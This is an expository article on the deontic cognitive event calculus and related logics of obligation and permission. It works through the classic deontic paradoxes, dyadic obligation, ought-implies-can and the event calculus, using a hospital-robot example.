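# The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus and Automated Reasoning about Obligations, Permissions and Prohibitions

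## Why anyone would want a proof that an action is permitted

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal language with rules of inference. A programmer can use it to write down what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do at particular times, and a program can then prove conclusions from those statements. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues developed it at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, mainly to reason about the ethics of actions by robots and other artificial agents. "Deontic" refers to obligation, "cognitive" refers to states of mind such as belief, and the event calculus is an older formalism for describing which events happen and what they change.

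*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses DCEC to formalise a principle about when an agent may do something that has both good and bad effects. Researchers have also used DCEC to model virtue ethics and *akrasia*, giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles. Other groups pursue similar aims with other tools. For instance, *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), motivated partly by legal reasoning, adds obligations to the situation calculus, another logical language for actions and their effects.

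DCEC builds on a 2006 proposal that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is permitted. Understanding the proposal requires a few terms from logic.

### Formulas, rules and proofs

A formula is a sentence of an artificial language whose grammar rules out ambiguity. In propositional logic, the simplest such language, single letters stand for whole statements, and the symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". If *d* stands for "the robot gives the dose" and *c* for "the chart shows a dose", then *d* → *c* means "if the robot gives the dose, the chart shows a dose". First-order logic also represents the structure within a statement. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so it can express "every patient on the ward has a chart" in a form that lets inference rules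 apply to the statement's parts.

An inference rule is a pattern for deriving one formula from others. The best known, modus ponens, derives *Q* from *P* and *P* → *Q*. For example, it derives *c* from *d* and *d* → *c*. The rule depends only on the shape of the formulas, so someone who knows nothing about medicine can check that a step obeys it.

A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. It proves the last formula in the list. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) defines proof in essentially this way for a small fragment of DCEC. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ for "there is a proof of φ from the set of premises Γ". When the reasoner is a robot, Γ is its background theory, which contains everything it takes as given about the world, the agents in it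 and the norms.

Four properties decide how much a proof is worth.

A system of rules is *sound* if it proves only what follows from the premises. A rule for inferring *d* from *d* → *c* and *c* would be unsound, since a nurse may have given the dose that the chart shows. A system is *complete* if it proves everything that follows from the premises. A system whose only rule is modus ponens is incomplete, because it cannot derive *d* from *d* ∧ *c*.

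A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, so a background theory that contains both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" is inconsistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) shows, any formula follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Suppose a theory Γ contains *P* and ¬*P*, and take any formula *Q*. If we assume ¬*Q*, we can still derive both *P* and ¬*P* from Γ. The assumption has led to a contradiction, so the rules let us infer ¬¬*Q*, and therefore *Q*. If *Q* is "the robot may switch off the ventilator", an inconsistent theory yields a valid proof of it.

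Finally, a logic is *decidable* if some mechanical procedure can take any formula and always finish with a correct report of whether it is a theorem. Propositional logic is decidable because a truth table can check a formula under every combination of true and false. First-order logic is undecidable. A program can be written to find a proof whenever one exists, given enough time, but it may search forever when none does. DCEC contains first-order logic, so it has the same problem. A robot that waits for a proof that an action is permitted will need a deadline and a policy for what to do if it finds no proof in time.

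### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic adds symbols for what agents must, must not and may do. One new symbol is enough to start with. Write O for "it is obligatory that" and let *a* stand for "the robot alerts the doctor". The other notions then come from O and negation:

| Notion | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | O*a* | the robot must alert the doctor |
| Prohibition | O¬*a* | the robot must not alert the doctor |
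| Permission | ¬O¬*a* | the robot may alert the doctor |

A prohibition is an obligation not to act, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. We could equally start with permission and define an obligation to alert the doctor as the absence of permission not to alert the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to Ockham and finds it quite explicitly in Leibniz.

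The scheme relates obligation to permission as necessity relates to possibility. The large difference is that whatever is necessary is true, while people and machines often violate obligations. If you must return a friend's car by noon, it follows that you may not keep it until evening, but not that you will have returned it by one o'clock.

Traditionally, every action also falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden or optional. This works only if obligations never conflict. If a badly drafted hospital code yields both O*a* and O¬*a*, then by the definitions in the table, alerting the doctor and staying quiet are each obligatory and not permitted. A robot limited to permitted actions could do neither.

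Permission in the sense of ¬O¬*a* is *weak* permission. *Strong* permission exists where a norm explicitly grants it, as in "nurses may override the robot's schedule". The difference matters when someone asks for a proof. If a hospital code has no rule about humming, we cannot prove from it that humming is forbidden. That does not prove that humming is permitted, because Γ ⊬ O¬*h* (no proof of a prohibition) is a weaker claim than Γ ⊢ ¬O¬*h* (a proof that there is no prohibition). To make such permissions provable, someone has to write them into the theory one by one or add a general principle that whatever the code does not forbid is allowed. That principle is convenient, but it also permits anything the drafters forgot to forbid.

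### The proposal of 2006

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, start from robots that work in hospitals and on battlefields. They ask how anyone can ensure that such machines behave ethically, and how people can know this in advance, for reasons set out in plain English. Their answer is that robots should perform only those actions that a program can prove ethically permissible in a deontic logic selected by humans. (In their usage the phrase "deontic logic" covers the ethical code as well as the logic that expresses it.)

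In this method, human overseers first choose an ethical code. The paper expresses no preference among ethical theories and allows mixtures, such as a utilitarian rule for dosing painkillers alongside a duty-based rule about mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into formulas. The engineers add general truths, for example that if one moment is later than a second and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. They also add particular facts, such as a hospital's floor plan. Together these formulas make up the background theory, from which a theorem prover tries to prove that a proposed action is permissible. If the prover cannot reach a verdict, the robot stops while people work out the answer using interactive reasoning software. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that such a theory would hold at most about four million formulas, which they thought the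 reasoning software of 2006 could handle fast enough. They illustrated the method with two robots in an intensive care unit.

The proofs are meant to establish two conditions:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all relevant actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Taken alone, the demand for permissible actions can be met by a robot that never moves. Such a robot breaks no rule against harmful movement, but it also doesn't give anyone their medicine. The demand that robots carry out their obligations rules out this inaction, but with a qualification about conflicts that the paper leaves open. The ban on impermissible actions has no such qualification, so a robot still cannot comply with a code that both requires and forbids the same act.

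One of the paper's reasons for wanting a proof that an action is permitted is that ethicists, from Aristotle to bioethics textbook writers, put theories and dilemmas into declarative sentences and reason from one sentence to the next. Even utilitarians, who attach numbers to outcomes, must eventually state what someone ought to do and defend it by argument. This is a fair description of published ethics, but it is weaker support for the idea that a finite list of sentences can capture an experienced nurse's judgement. Bringsjord and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that their approach is useless where humans cannot formulate a code. In such cases, they advise keeping robots out of life-or-death work altogether.

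The paper also cites logic's long record in computer science and AI, but its main argument is about trust. A robot that behaves well in a thousand trials may still do something terrible on the next run, because past successes do not entail future ones. A proof's conclusion, however, does follow from its premises. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), the slides for a talk the same year, puts it more bluntly: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." The slides call logic the only hope, while the paper allows that some approach without logic might succeed, though it identifies none.

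The comparison makes proof look slightly better than it is, because a proof's conclusion is no more certain than its premises. People learn inductively, by looking, that the floor plan is right or that the drug in the drawer matches its label. But proof does help engineers trace failures. If a robot with a sound prover does wrong after proving an action permissible, then either a premise was false, the code allowed something it should not have, or the machine did something other than what the proof was about. Engineers can check for each of these separately, whereas a thousand successful trials would give them much less information about the cause.

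This kind of trust also depends on people being able to read the proofs. Many theorem provers use resolution, which is efficient but produces proofs that few people can follow. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted natural deduction instead, a style of proof that copies how mathematicians argue. Mathematicians suppose something, work out what follows, then withdraw the supposition and keep what they have established.

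### What the robot needs besides norms

A robot needs more than a code of norms and a prover to behave well. Briggs illustrates this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a deliberately silly task. A robot stands in a room of soda-can towers and has a single ethical rule, which is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. The robot refuses an order to knock it down, but when told to stand in front of it and then go straight, it drives into the tower, because nothing in its theory connects driving forward with a falling tower. The rule was sound and the robot applied it correctly, but it had no model of what its actions cause.

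Briggs then repairs that fault and considers an operator who lies. The operator says that the robot's sensor is malfunctioning and the tower is really green, and a robot that believes this knocks the tower over. A robot that trusts its own sensors is still deceived by a false claim that the owner has given the tower away. A robot that stops believing anyone who has issued a forbidden order becomes useless as soon as an honest user mixes up two towers. To distinguish a liar from a confused user, the robot has to represent what the operator believes and intends.

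So the system needs four parts: norms, a model of events and time, a model of minds, and a prover to reason over all of them. The 2006 method already included events, time and agents. DCEC adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, each tied to an agent and a moment. The moment matters, according to Govindarajulu and colleagues, because many ethical principles depend on what an agent believed and intended when it acted, not on what it came to believe afterwards. They also want the prover to handle causation and simple arithmetic, explain its reasoning in a form people can check, and find the most ethical action available as well as judge a proposed one.

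A small hospital case puts all four parts to work:

1. The robot ought to give a patient a dose by noon.
2. If it gives the dose, it ought not to alert the doctor.
3. If it does not give the dose, it ought to alert the doctor.
4. It does not give the dose.

A ward could adopt the three rules, and on some day the fourth sentence would be true. A reader can see that the robot has failed in one duty and now has another, to alert the doctor. This second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because the robot has violated a different obligation. A reasoner that handles the case properly must derive the duty to alert, must not also derive a duty to keep quiet, and must record the missed dose as a violation.

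The example also requires the other parts of the calculus. At ten to twelve the robot has not given the dose but has not violated any norm, so the reasoner needs a clock and a record of what has happened so far. If the dispenser has jammed without the robot detecting it, the robot may believe that it gave the dose and validly conclude that it must not disturb the doctor. The fault then lies in the robot's belief rather than in the norms.

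The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues gave a version about a surgeon who ought to operate and does not. They raised it as a difficulty for their own proposal, because their two conditions describe robots that always do as they should and don't cover what to do after a human or machine has failed in a duty. The puzzle causes problems even before the conditions are applied, since every straightforward translation of the four sentences into standard deontic logic either produces a contradiction or makes one of the sentences follow from another.

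## Obligation as truth in ideal worlds, and where that fails

Standard deontic logic (SDL), which fails on the hospital robot's four sentences, treats obligation as truth in ideal worlds. "It is obligatory that *p*" means, roughly, that *p* is true in every world where all obligations are met.

SDL descends from "Deontic Logic", a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Ernst Mally had tried a symbolic logic of "ought" in 1926, but his axioms implied that whatever is the case ought to be the case, which made his "ought" useless. Von Wright started instead from the similarity between permission and possibility. His later paper *Deontic Logics* restates the system as three axioms added to propositional logic. Something is permitted exactly when its negation is not obligatory. "*p* or *q*" is permitted exactly when *p* is permitted or *q* is. For any *p*, either *p* or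 its negation is permitted. In 1951 von Wright applied these operators to acts, but later logicians applied them to whole statements and by the 1960s had developed the family of systems now called standard.

### Axioms and worlds

SDL contains all of propositional logic and adds three principles:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
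- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem, meaning that we can prove it without premises, then O*p* is a theorem too.

K and necessitation together give a rule called inheritance. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and K then gives O*p* → O*q*. So whatever follows logically from an obligatory statement is also obligatory. Most of the problems below depend on this rule.

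O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Each world has a set of worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint. O*p* is true at a world if *p* is true in all of these acceptable worlds, and *p* is permitted if it is true in at least one of them. A world need not be acceptable from its own standpoint, so people can violate their obligations. Every world must have at least one acceptable world, which makes D valid, because if O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* would have to be both true and false in that acceptable world.

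Necessitation seems strange even on its own. Under this rule, it is obligatory that the robot either gives the dose or doesn't, and SDL cannot consistently express that nothing is obligatory, though this was presumably true before there were any rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as mostly a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied class of modal logics and that few people have defended on its merits.

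### Posting the letter and killing gently

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the earliest well-known puzzle about inheritance in 1941. Let *m* stand for "the letter is mailed", *b* for "the letter is burned", and ∨ for "or".

1. O*m* (premise)
2. *m* → (*m* ∨ *b*) (a tautology)
3. O*m* → O(*m* ∨ *b*) (from 2, by inheritance)
4. O(*m* ∨ *b*) (from 1 and 3)

We started with a duty to mail the letter and derived a duty to mail it or burn it. Someone who burns the letter meets the derived duty and could claim to have acted rightly in that respect.

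James Forrester's 1984 puzzle of the gentle murder is a more serious problem. Let *k* stand for "Smith kills Jones" and *g* for "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. O¬*k* (Smith ought not to kill Jones)
2. *k* → O*g* (if Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it gently)
3. *k* (Smith kills Jones)
4. O*g* (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. *g* → *k* (killing gently is killing, which we treat as a theorem)
6. O*g* → O*k* (from 5, by inheritance)
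7. O*k* (from 4 and 6)

Lines 1 and 7 together contradict D. We could block line 4 by writing the second premise as O(*k* → *g*), which puts the whole conditional under the obligation. But that formula already follows from O¬*k*, so the rule about gentleness would add nothing to the ban on killing. O¬*k* also implies that it ought to be the case that if Smith kills Jones, he does it brutally.

### The missed dose in SDL

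The same choice about where to put O decides what happens to the hospital robot. As before, *d* means that the robot gives the dose and *a* that it alerts the doctor. Chisholm worded his first conditional as "it ought to be that if …" and his second as "if …, then he ought …". Translating the robot's rules in that way gives a contradiction:

1. O*d*
2. O(*d* → ¬*a*)
3. ¬*d* → O*a*
4. ¬*d*
5. O¬*a* (from 1 and 2, by K)
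6. O*a* (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
7. ¬O¬*a* (from 6, by D), which contradicts line 5

The O in each conditional can be placed outside or inside it, so there are three other combinations. All three are consistent, but each makes at least one rule redundant.

| Second sentence | Third sentence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| O(*d* → ¬*a*) | O(¬*d* → *a*) | the third sentence follows from O*d* |
| *d* → O¬*a* | ¬*d* → O*a* | the second sentence follows from ¬*d* |
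| *d* → O¬*a* | O(¬*d* → *a*) | both of these |

O(¬*d* → *a*) follows from O*d* by inheritance, because *d* → (¬*d* → *a*) is a tautology. The formula *d* → O¬*a* follows from ¬*d* because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true.

The redundancy means that the formula has lost the content of the rule. O(¬*d* → *a*) follows from O*d*, but so does the corresponding formula in which the robot that misses a dose wipes its log instead of alerting the doctor. In the first row of the table, the robot that has missed the dose can still derive O¬*a*, a duty to keep quiet, and cannot derive any duty to alert the doctor.

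Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, discuss a translation that avoids both faults. It uses a stronger conditional, □(*d* → O¬*a*) and □(¬*d* → O*a*), where □ means "necessarily". The four formulas are then consistent and independent, but they imply both O*d* and O*a*. In every ideal world, the robot therefore gives the dose and also alerts the doctor, although the alert was meant only for a missed dose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In its example, a person who will break a promise ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

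### When duties conflict

The contradiction in the hospital case depends on axiom D, so one might drop D and accept that duties sometimes conflict. Suppose a ward's code yields both O*a* and O¬*a*, and let *x* be any statement, such as "the robot switches off the ventilator".

1. O*a*
2. O¬*a*
3. *a* → (¬*a* → *x*) (a tautology)
4. O(*a* → (¬*a* → *x*)) (from 3, by necessitation)
5. O(¬*a* → *x*) (from 1 and 4, by K)
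6. O*x* (from 2 and 5, by K)

Logicians call this deontic explosion. Without D, the theory is still consistent, and the robot's beliefs about the floor plan are unaffected. But every action is now obligatory, and since *x* could equally be "the robot does not switch off the ventilator", every action is also forbidden. This happens because no world is acceptable, so every statement is vacuously true in all acceptable worlds.

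Logics that tolerate conflict block the derivation by dropping one of the principles it uses. Some do not allow O*p* and O*q* to be combined into O(*p* ∧ *q*), some restrict inheritance, and some reject the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything. Each of these changes also blocks unobjectionable inferences. Suppose the robot has conflicting duties about the doctor, and separately ought to visit ward B and ought to bring the charts if it visits. None of the three strategies lets us infer that it ought to bring the charts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes for an example of the same form. Newer "adaptive" logics withdraw a principle only for the duties that actually conflict.

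Another response is that SDL describes only what is obligatory all things considered. Someone who has promised to come to lunch and whose child starts choking has two duties in a loose sense, but all things considered only the duty to the child remains. For a robot, some person or system must therefore decide which duty takes precedence before the formulas reach the prover.

### Obligation given a condition

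No combination of O and → translates the robot's rules faithfully, so the main repair introduces a two-place operator, O(ψ/φ), which means "ψ is obligatory given φ". The operator is basic, not built from a one-place O and an "if". An unconditional obligation Oψ becomes an obligation given something trivially true.

The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson supplied a meaning for it in 1969. Instead of sorting worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, he ranked them from better to worse. O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in all of the best worlds where φ holds. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, illustrates the approach with a four-world model of Chisholm's puzzle. The hospital case needs the same number:

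| World | Dose given | Doctor alerted | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | yes | no | best |
| *w*2 | yes | yes | second |
| *w*3 | no | yes | third |
| *w*4 | no | no | worst |

The best world overall is *w*1, where the robot gives the dose, so O*d* is true. The best world with the dose given is again *w*1, where the robot does not alert the doctor, so O(¬*a*/*d*) is true. The best world without the dose is *w*3, where the robot alerts the doctor, so O(*a*/¬*d*) is true. If the actual world is *w*3 or *w*4, then ¬*d* is also true, so all four sentences are true at once and therefore consistent.

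They are also independent. If we swap *w*3 and *w*4 in the ranking, only the rule about missed doses becomes false. If we swap *w*1 and *w*2, only the rule about keeping quiet does. If we move *w*3 and *w*4 above the other two, only the duty to give the dose fails. And if the actual world is *w*1, the three norms hold but the dose is not missed.

SDL could not do this because it cannot rank one unacceptable world above another. The new operator also differs from an ordinary "if" because adding information to the condition can reverse the obligation. In this model, the robot ought not to alert the doctor, but given a missed dose, it ought to.

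However, "best" can be defined in two ways. Parent distinguishes an *optimal* world, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which has no better alternative. Suppose the robot has one dose and two patients who need it, and nobody can compare saving the first with saving the second. Neither outcome is optimal, so if "best" means optimal, there are no best worlds and everything becomes obligatory again, including giving the dose to nobody. If "best" means maximal, both outcomes are best and the robot ought to give the dose to one patient or the other, which seems right. The two definitions agree when every pair of worlds is comparable, but cycles, where each outcome is worse than the next, can leave no best world under either.

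### From conditional duties to duties

A robot has to act, so at some point it must turn "given a missed dose, alert the doctor" into "alert the doctor". This step is called detachment, and there are two forms of it:

- **Factual detachment:** from φ and O(ψ/φ), infer Oψ.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Oφ and O(ψ/φ), infer Oψ.

Factual and deontic detachment each look reasonable, but using both brings back the conflict that the new operator was supposed to remove. In the hospital case, ¬*d* and O(*a*/¬*d*) give O*a* by factual detachment, while O*d* and O(¬*a*/*d*) give O¬*a* by deontic detachment. The robot must then both alert the doctor and not alert the doctor.

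Hansson's semantics keeps deontic detachment. If φ holds in all the best worlds, those worlds are also among the best φ-worlds, so if ψ is obligatory given φ, ψ holds in them too. Factual detachment fails in the model above. In *w*4, the robot has missed the dose and, given that, ought to alert the doctor, yet O¬*a* is still true because nobody disturbs the doctor in the best world overall. O¬*a* makes some sense before noon, when the robot can still do its duty, but is useless as advice after that.

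Philosophers who favour factual detachment say that conditionals like "if the robot gives the dose, it ought to keep quiet" guide action only when the robot does give the dose. The gentle murder case poses a problem for this view. If Smith is going to kill Jones but could still refrain, unrestricted factual detachment makes it obligatory for him to kill Jones gently. A robot reasoning this way could acquire a new duty by deciding to neglect an old one.

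The usual compromise allows factual detachment only when φ is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. At ten to twelve it is not settled that the dose will be missed, so the robot still ought to give it. After noon the miss is settled, and the duty to alert the doctor detaches.

One way to model a settled fact is to delete the worlds it rules out. Deleting *w*1 and *w*2 leaves *w*3 as the best world, so O*a* is correctly true. But *d* is false in every remaining world, so O*d* becomes false and O¬*d* becomes true, and the theory no longer represents the violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a similar loss, the "drowning problem", in defeasible logics, which can withdraw conclusions when new facts arrive. To record the violation, the robot must represent that the duty to give the dose held earlier. DCEC can represent this because its obligation operator has four places, for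 the agent, the time, the condition and the required action.

Two other proposals keep more of both kinds of detachment. José Carmo and Andrew Jones separate ideal from actual obligations. In the hospital case, their system would derive that the robot ideally ought to give the dose and keep quiet, but actually ought to alert the doctor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide action. The other proposal strengthens the conclusion of deontic detachment, so that O*d* and O(¬*a*/*d*) yield only the combined duty O(*d* ∧ ¬*a*). This is compatible with O*a* as long as O¬*a* cannot be derived from the combined duty, so the proposal has to give up inheritance, which would allow that derivation.

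### Reasons to doubt that these are paradoxes

Some logicians think that Ross's puzzle rests on an elementary confusion. "Mail it or burn it" is a weaker statement than "mail it", and it sounds wrong only because a speaker who knows that the letter must be mailed would never say the weaker thing. Someone who burns the letter still violates the duty to mail it. This reply seems right for SDL, since O(*m* ∨ *b*) does not imply that burning is permitted. The derived duty causes no problem for a program that checks each proposed action against all the robot's duties. But a planner that picks one derived duty and looks for the easiest way to satisfy it might burn the letter.

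A similar reply to Forrester is that he mistakes the scope of the obligation. The norm concerns how a killing is done if one occurs, so it never makes the killing itself obligatory. This reply is plausible, but it does little to defend SDL, which cannot express a norm of that form.

Chisholm's puzzle is harder to dismiss. As the Internet Encyclopedia points out, there is no independent reason to believe that the four sentences are inconsistent or that one of them follows from another, and ordinary moral and legal codes are full of rules about apologies, fines and repairs. A better reply is that the puzzle leaves out time. The robot ought to give the dose before noon and to alert the doctor afterwards, so the duties never compete. This works for the hospital but not for an example that Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which the order of events makes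 no difference. There ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog and no sign if there is none, and there is a dog.

Pigozzi and van der Torre also report that some researchers consider the topic exhausted because the literature contains so many solutions. The examples are still the first test for any new deontic logic.

A more radical objection to all of these derivations is that commands are neither true nor false, so perhaps nothing can follow from them. This is Jørgensen's dilemma, named after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. A common answer is to distinguish a norm from a statement that the norm exists. "You may park here for an hour" creates a permission when an official says it and reports one when a passer-by does, and the report can be true or false. A robot's formulas can likewise report what the ward's code requires. We still need to decide what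 the code requires beyond its written text. If it requires *p* and requires *q*, for example, it isn't obvious that it requires *p* ∧ *q*.

### Permission, and the choice of tea or coffee

In SDL, permission is weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. Every statement is therefore obligatory, forbidden or optional as a matter of logic, even if the code does not mention it. But a legal system can have gaps. For example, before any law addressed the matter, it may have been undecided whether a website could store people's search data. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests adding an operator for "according to this normative system" to express that the system does not explicitly make an action obligatory, optional or forbidden.

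Strong permission, which a norm explicitly grants, needs something of this sort. Not everyone accepts it as a separate notion. Von Wright came to hold that one cannot define permission as the negation of an obligation, but Ross (1968) disputes this in *Directives and Norms*.

An everyday offer shows what is at stake. If a host says "you may have tea or coffee", the guest concludes that tea is allowed and that coffee is allowed. Write P for "it is permitted that", *t* for tea and *c* for coffee. In SDL, as in von Wright's axioms, P(*t* ∨ *c*) means only that at least one of them is permitted. The obvious remedy is to add a free-choice rule, from P(*t* ∨ *c*) to P*t* ∧ P*c*. But let *f* stand for "the guest sets fire to the house":

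1. P*t* (premise)
2. P(*t* ∨ *f*) (from 1, since an acceptable world with tea is an acceptable world with tea or fire)
3. P*f* (from 2, by free choice)

If anything is permitted, everything is. Blocking line 2 does not help much, because "tea" is logically equivalent to "tea with fire, or tea without fire". If we can replace a statement with an equivalent one, then by the free-choice rule, permission to have tea implies permission to have tea while burning the house down. Huimin Dong describes the same problem in a keynote abstract in the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), and traces it to monotonic reasoning, in which extra information never cancels a conclusion.

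Under one semantics for strong permission, an action is permitted only if every way of doing it ends without a violation. The free-choice rule is then valid, because every way of having coffee is a way of having tea or coffee. Line 2 fails, because one way of having "tea or fire" is arson. But having tea during the arson is also one way of having tea, so either tea is not permitted or having it during the arson is permitted too. Dong proposes adding a notion of normality to address this problem. A programmer can often avoid it by writing the host's offer as P*t* ∧ P*c*, provided that whoever translates the English recognizes that "or" here permits each option.

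### What an agent can do

The formulas so far leave out the agent, and truth in ideal worlds is a poor guide to action when an agent cannot choose which world results. John Horty's example is a gambler with five dollars, who can keep them or make a bet that leaves either ten dollars or nothing. In the best world the gambler bets and wins. So it ought to be that the gambler bets, but without knowing the odds we have no reason to say that the gambler ought to bet. Horty's remedy is to rank actions instead of single outcomes. One action is better than another if each of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the other, and not vice versa. Neither betting nor keeping the money is better by this test, so neither is obligatory.

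Horty works in STIT logic, which has an operator for "the agent sees to it that". Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, use this logic to distinguish ten versions of the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. Let [*r*]*d* mean that the robot makes a choice that guarantees the dose, and ◇ mean "it is now possible that". Each row of the table states a condition that must hold if the robot ought to give the dose.

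| Ought implies … | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬O¬*d* | the dose is not also forbidden |
| actual possibility | ◇*d* | the patient can still get the dose |
| ability | ◇[*r*]*d* | the robot has a choice that guarantees the dose |
| violability | ◇¬*d* | the patient might not get the dose |
| refrainability | ◇[*r*]¬[*r*]*d* | the robot can refrain from guaranteeing the dose |
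| opportunity | ◇*d* ∧ ◇¬*d* | the matter is still open |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[*r*]*d* ∧ ◇*d* ∧ ◇¬*d* | the robot can guarantee the dose, and the matter is open |
| control | ◇[*r*]*d* ∧ ◇[*r*]¬*d* | the robot can guarantee either result |
| a norm of possibility | O◇*d* | it ought to be possible for the patient to get the dose |
| a norm of ability | O◇[*r*]*d* | the robot ought to be able to guarantee the dose |

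The logical-possibility version is axiom D. Violability rules out the empty obligations that necessitation creates. Von Wright had already denied in 1951 that such obligations exist.

Van Berkel and Lyon build proof systems for sixteen combinations of assumptions and use them to determine which versions imply others. Anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the actual and logical possibility versions. The norm of ability is independent of all three. To show that logical possibility does not imply it, they search for a proof and construct a counterexample from the failed search. For the violability, refrainability, opportunity and control versions, they first have to redefine obligation to cover only what can fail to happen. This makes the violability version true by definition, and they concede that the redefinition may look ad hoc.

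Suppose two patients are each due a dose at noon and a robot can reach only one of them. In SDL, the two duties imply a duty to give both doses. If obligation implies actual possibility, the robot can then prove that it can give both, which contradicts the fact that it can reach only one patient. This contradiction arises even though neither duty is the negation of the other.

Suppose that the dispenser jams at five to twelve and only a nurse could free it in time. Under actual possibility, the robot's duty can survive because the patient can still get the dose. Under ability, the duty lapses, and the robot violates nothing if the patient goes without. That seems fair if the jam was bad luck, but it also excuses a robot that caused the jam, unless another norm forbids a robot to disable itself. Under the norm of ability, the duty can survive the jam, and the robot ought to be able to guarantee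 the dose even though it cannot.

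## Events, time and norms that begin and end

After the dispenser jams, whether the robot still has a duty to give the dose depends on when the jam happened, what it changed and whether anyone has fixed it since. Deontic operators don't represent these facts, so DCEC uses the event calculus for them. Kowalski and Sergot (1986) introduced the first version in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, mainly for updating databases and understanding narratives. In conventional databases, updates were assumed to arrive in the same order as the events they described. Kowalski and Sergot recorded the events themselves, so that a program could accept a late report of an event and revise its conclusions about everything since.

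Their version was a logic program. Later researchers produced several dialects, including one in first-order logic that Shanahan explains in *The Event Calculus Explained*.

### What holds at a given time

The reasoner starts with a list of which events happen when and a description of what each kind of event changes, and infers which facts hold at each time. A fact that can change, such as "the dispenser works", is called a fluent.

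| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(*a*, *t*) | event *a* occurs at time *t* |
| Initiates(*a*, *f*, *t*) | if *a* occurs at *t*, fluent *f* starts to hold |
| Terminates(*a*, *f*, *t*) | if *a* occurs at *t*, fluent *f* stops holding |
| HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) | fluent *f* is true at *t* |
| Clipped(*t*1, *f*, *t*2) | some event between *t*1 and *t*2 terminates *f* |

The core axiom connects them:

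HoldsAt(*f*, *t*2) ← Happens(*a*, *t*1) ∧ Initiates(*a*, *f*, *t*1) ∧ *t*1 < *t*2 ∧ ¬Clipped(*t*1, *f*, *t*2)

A fluent holds at time *t*2 if an event at an earlier time *t*1 started it and nothing has stopped it in between. A similar axiom covers fluents that hold from time 0. Because *t*1 must be strictly earlier than *t*2, a fluent does not yet hold at the moment of the event that starts it. It still holds at the moment of the event that ends it.

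We can also use the same axioms to explain a result or plan for one. If we know that the patient went without the dose and want to know why, we can search for a sequence of events that would have led to that result. To plan, we search for a sequence that would lead to a result we want.

### The robot's morning and the frame problem

Suppose that at moment 0 the dispenser works and the patient has not had the dose. Then:

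1. The doctor prescribes the dose.
2. The robot wipes down a table.
3. The dispenser jams.
4. The robot operates the dispenser.
5. The clock reaches noon.
6. The robot alerts the doctor.

We need two fluents for now, Working and Given. A jam terminates Working. Operating the dispenser initiates Given if Working holds at the time.

We cannot prove that the dispenser still works at moment 3, just before the jam takes effect. We have not stated that wiping a table leaves dispensers alone, so the axioms allow for the wiping to have broken it. Shanahan makes the same point with a standard example in which someone loads a gun, sneezes and shoots. The victim's death does not follow, because the sneeze might have unloaded the gun. We could write down every non-effect, but a hundred kinds of event and a hundred fluents would need almost ten thousand such sentences. The frame problem is how to represent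 what actions do without listing everything they leave unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described it in the late 1960s.

The event calculus solves it by assuming that the stated effects are the only effects and the stated events are the only events. In logic, this means replacing each list of "if" statements with an "if and only if", known as its completion:

- Terminates(*a*, *f*, *t*) ↔ *a* = Jam ∧ *f* = Working
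- Initiates(*a*, *f*, *t*) ↔ *a* = Dispense ∧ *f* = Given ∧ HoldsAt(Working, *t*)
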